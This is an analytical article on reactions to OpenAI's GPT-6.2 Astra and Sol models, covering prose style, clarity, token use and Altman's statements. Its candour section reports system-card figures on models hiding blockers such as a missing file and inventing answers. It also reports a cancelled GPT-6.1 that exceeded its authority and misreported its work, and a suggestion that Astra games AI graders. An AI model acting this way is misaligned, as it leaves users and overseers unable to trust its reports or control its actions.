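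The announcement also quotes two customers on how Astra communicates. Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found Astra's test reports "clearer and more concise". John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street said developers could follow its messages more easily while it worked on code. OpenAI chose both quotes, and neither man describes a measurement. The announcement's test results fall into nine groups, from computer use to abstract reasoning, and none covers prose. None of the GPT-5.2 results did either.

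The model impressed some programmers who still could not work with it. In *Astra for Coding*, Armin Ronacher (2026) describes letting Astra work for 35 hours on a new variant of Python, free to organise the work and keep its own notes. It used about 4 billion tokens and produced nothing he valued, and he learned nothing about how to set up a better run. His criticism concerns software engineering, so it provides little evidence about Astra's prose.

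### Counting words

The marketing firm Graphite counted stylistic habits in Astra's prose. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) reports that Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers. But it used sentences that say what something isn't, such as "This isn't a delay, it's a change of plan", about 12 times as often as they did.

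The October update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) found that the word choice of OpenAI's models had moved further from human writing, while that of Anthropic's Claude models had moved closer. OpenAI may therefore have removed the habits readers had learned to spot without making the prose more natural overall. Other companies' models have their own habits. Druck found that Claude used comparisons like "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as people did.

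According to *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026), the website Parse compared four ChatGPT models' answers to the same 1,500 prompts and found that the share containing the word "I'd" rose sharply over time. Mignon Fogarty, who dislikes chatbots referring to themselves as "I", took this as confirmation that ChatGPT talks about itself more than it used to.

Because the prompts were the same, a change in what users ask about can't explain the rise. The length of the answers might. Suppose a model uses "I'd" at random, once every 1,000 words on average. The share of *n*-word answers that contain it at least once is then

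1 − e^(−n/1000),

which is 18% for answers of 200 words and 33% for answers of 400. A model that wrote longer answers in exactly the same style would score much higher on Parse's count.

Even if the style did change, the writing didn't necessarily get worse. "I'd take the earlier train" is a better answer for most travellers than "It may be advisable to consider an earlier departure". If OpenAI trained its models to make direct recommendations, "I'd" would become more common and the answers more useful. Fogarty discusses the count in the same newsletter as Friedman's claim that training on code makes models sound robotic, but more first-person contractions are hardly evidence of that.

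### First reactions to GPT-6.2

The Chinese technology site GeekPark (极客公园) collected the complaints about GPT-6.2 within a day of its release. Its article *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) reports that Shumer called the model basically unusable eight minutes after it came out. He had probably tried it beforehand, as he had with earlier models.

Mollick used GPT-6.2 Astra to build an interactive model of an elevator that rises through the clouds into space. But he found the AI model erratic, odd and harder to steer than its predecessors, and called it OpenAI's first leading release since GPT-4.5 that wasn't a clear improvement. GPT-4.5, his previous example of a disappointing launch, was the model a developer had cited in January as the one that wrote well.

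Dan Shipper thought GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than Claude Fable 5.2. He said that its writing had become so brief that it was obscure, and that it often stopped halfway through a coding job. His opinion deserves some weight because reviewers at Every, his company, had praised GPT-5.5's writing in April, so he was not simply hostile to OpenAI's models.

Theo Browne, a programmer with a large following among developers, wrote the longest criticism, an essay on why he hated GPT-6.2 Astra. He still rated its code reviews highly, and it had designed a change to his servers that saved him $25,000 a month. He thought Claude Opus would have been too cautious to explore that change.

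But Browne also said that Astra lost track of his request, which was to rewrite a compiler (a program that translates code) in another programming language. Astra worked for seven days without improving anything, and its attempts to make the compiler smaller slowed it down by 56%. After Browne forbade it to work on size, it ran for another four days and submitted nothing. Claude Opus had finished the project in two weeks for about $20,000.

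Ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He meant that it could solve extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what the user wanted. He considered it very useful to people who could set up tasks that did not require this judgement. Most of the feedback he saw was negative, though some users liked the model.

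These are the opinions of prominent users who knew which model they were testing, and most date from its first days. One measurement in OpenAI's system card is consistent with them. GeekPark reports that Astra's score on a set of mental health questions fell from 58.7% to 53.3% because the model hurried to answer instead of asking about the person's situation.

Mowshowitz quotes a better result from SemiAnalysis, which gave Astra 37.6% for alignment on a test called GDPx, compared with 9.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and protected personal data, though a model that is careful about permission can evidently still misunderstand an assignment.

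### Style, clarity and candour

The complaints about GPT-6.2 don't distinguish between its prose style, the clarity of its explanations and its candour about failures. A model could improve greatly in one and get worse in another.

Shipper's remark about excessive brevity is the clearest criticism of style. Browne noticed a lack of variety. He and a friend each asked Astra to design an original level for a different game, and both got a water level built around bells, called "Bellwether". Either design might have seemed original on its own, but the repetition resembles the narrowing that Zhang and colleagues measured in other models.

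Writing is clear when the reader can understand it and act on it. When Browne asked why his working copies of a project had become slow, Astra wrote four long paragraphs about how a package manager stores files. He gave the same question to Claude Opus 5.5, which answered in one sentence that his solid-state drive was too slow. Nothing in Browne's account suggests that Astra's paragraphs were ungrammatical, but they left him to find the cause himself.

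Browne called this way of writing Astra's jargon. He found that using the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to ask for the simplest possible words made no difference. In another case, after working on a game level for two hours, the model stopped to ask him about a temporary file that it had created itself and given a name no human could have understood.

Shipper complained of too few words and Browne of too many, but both problems could arise if the model writes as though the reader already has all the information it gathered during the task. In that case, shortening its answers would not help, because they would still not explain what its terms refer to.

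Candour is easier to measure. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers whether a model admits that something, such as a missing file, blocked its work. GeekPark reports that GPT-6 Astra concealed the obstacle in 11.09% of cases, GPT-6.2 Astra in 22.28% and GPT-6.2 Sol in 24.08%. In a related test with a broken search tool, the share of invented answers rose from 7.58% to 23.00% when developers used the API.

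Someone judging only the prose might prefer the less honest report. Suppose a model has to summarise a company's first-quarter sales but can't open the file for March. "Sales rose 4% in the first quarter" reads more smoothly than "Sales rose 4% in January and February; I couldn't open the March file", but a manager would need to know that the March figures are missing.

Artificial Analysis found a related weakness when it tested models' factual knowledge. Of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the firm measures the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. GeekPark reports that this rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon it was 11%.

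### Altman's statement in November

Altman conceded part of the criticism in the models' announcement post, which Mowshowitz reproduces. He wrote that there was "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and that OpenAI would "prioritize that for upcoming releases". He added that the models' intelligence was "extraordinary", even if they took a little extra work.

In January, Altman had called GPT-5.2's writing a mistake, blamed it on OpenAI's decision to concentrate on reasoning and coding, and named GPT-4.5 as the standard for later versions. The November statement includes no admission of a mistake, no explanation and no model for comparison. "Nice to work with" is much vaguer than "better at writing". It could cover tone, clear explanations and a better grasp of requests, but it probably doesn't refer to telling users about a missing file.

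Altman promised to make the problem a priority, which is a somewhat firmer commitment than in January, when he said only that later models would "hopefully" write better. OpenAI had not released a successor to GPT-6.2 by early December, so no one could yet judge whether it had kept this promise.

Both statements defend the models' abilities but concede that people find the models unpleasant to use or read. Browne's experience was a failure of writing as Altman defined it in January, when he said he wanted a model to communicate clearly while it built an application.

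Limited staff time may again have been part of the cause. GeekPark reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, due in late September, after tests showed that it exceeded its authority and reported its work inaccurately. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the company had moved about a quarter of its product engineers to help the safety team. GeekPark infers from the timing that OpenAI then rushed to release GPT-6.2 to keep up with Anthropic and Google. Altman does not give this explanation in his post.

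### Did OpenAI tune the models to save money?

The blogger micjm suspected that OpenAI had tuned GPT-6.2 to save money, based on data from Agent Duel, a system micjm is building on top of the coding tool OpenCode. Agent Duel has models compete on developers' real work and collects votes on the results. For each model, micjm compared the median number of tokens with the opponents' median on the same completed tasks. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used ordinary amounts of reasoning, but both GPT-6.2 models used unusually little.

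The table gives each drop's p-value, the probability of seeing a drop at least that large by chance if nothing had changed.

| Comparison | Output tokens | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra | 0.022 | 0.0064 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0055 | 0.00013 |

Running four tests makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance. A strict correction multiplies each p-value by four, which leaves three below the usual limit of 0.05 but raises the one for Astra's output to 0.088. The chart of output tokens includes 18 models with more than 100 eligible votes each. micjm doesn't give the number for each model or name the statistical test.

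The drop in tokens is probably real, since OpenAI advertised lower token use. But explanations other than cost-cutting also fit the data.

The opponents may have changed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2, and if the newer opponents reason for longer, a GPT model's token use falls relative to theirs even if it uses as many tokens as before. Developers may also have selected lower reasoning levels for the new models, or the models may need less text to reach an answer. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems with fewer written steps than GPT-5.6 Sol.

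A small informal test suggests that the setting matters a great deal. Simon Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, published the cost of having each model draw a pelican on a bicycle at three reasoning levels. Dividing those costs by the price of output, and ignoring the very short prompt, gives the approximate number of tokens:

| Reasoning level | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Change |
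|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3,670 | 2,890 | −21% |
| Extra high | 6,770 | 4,430 | −35% |
| Maximum | 12,640 | 22,180 | +75% |

These figures come from one drawing per setting, so they could easily be unrepresentative. But they show that GPT-6.2 Astra can still reason at great length when a customer asks and pays for it.

OpenAI's motive for using fewer tokens is also less clear than it seems. Shorter answers to subscribers save OpenAI money, but subscribers also benefit because they can do more before reaching their usage limits. Developers pay by the token, so shorter reasoning reduces OpenAI's revenue along with its costs, and OpenAI cut Astra's price at the same time. OpenAI clearly aimed for efficiency, but the duels can't show whether it accepted worse answers to get it.

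They also don't show that less reasoning caused the complaints. Browne got four paragraphs in answer to his slow-drive question when one sentence would have been enough, and his compiler project failed after eleven days of work, so neither looks like a model stopping early. Shipper's complaints about obscure brevity and unfinished code fit micjm's explanation better. An experimenter could test this by asking GPT-6.2 for the same explanations at several reasoning levels and having readers judge them without knowing the level.

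Mowshowitz suspects another cause. He thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. If OpenAI trained the model on such grades, its answers could be impressive but hard for people to use. In its tests of fiction, Surge AI had found a similar gap between AI graders and expert writers.

### Compared with GPT-5.2

In both cases, OpenAI launched a model with strong technical results but no published measure of its prose, developers objected to the way it communicated, and Altman partly agreed. Neither complaint was based on a blind comparison with the previous model. For GPT-6.2, however, OpenAI had measured one of the faults itself and published the figure, which had doubled.

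GPT-6.2 also had a different audience from GPT-5.2, which was ChatGPT's main model and was used for tasks ranging from practice exams to emails. According to GeekPark, OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 in its tools for work and coding but had not added it to ordinary ChatGPT conversations by 18 November. Critics of GPT-6.2 were mostly people who give a model hours of work, where a confusing message can delay a whole project.

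The idea of a trade between code and prose also fits GPT-6.2 less well than GPT-5.2, which had improved greatly at coding. If OpenAI had given up clear writing to gain skill at code, GPT-6.2 should have scored higher than GPT-6 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Instead, GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 53 points and GPT-6.2 Sol fell by three points to 49. Sol did especially badly at answering questions about existing code, where its score fell by 14 points and it often missed important facts. Astra did improve in other technical fields, and it solved seven of 68 open mathematics problems in a test by Epoch AI, where the previous record was three.
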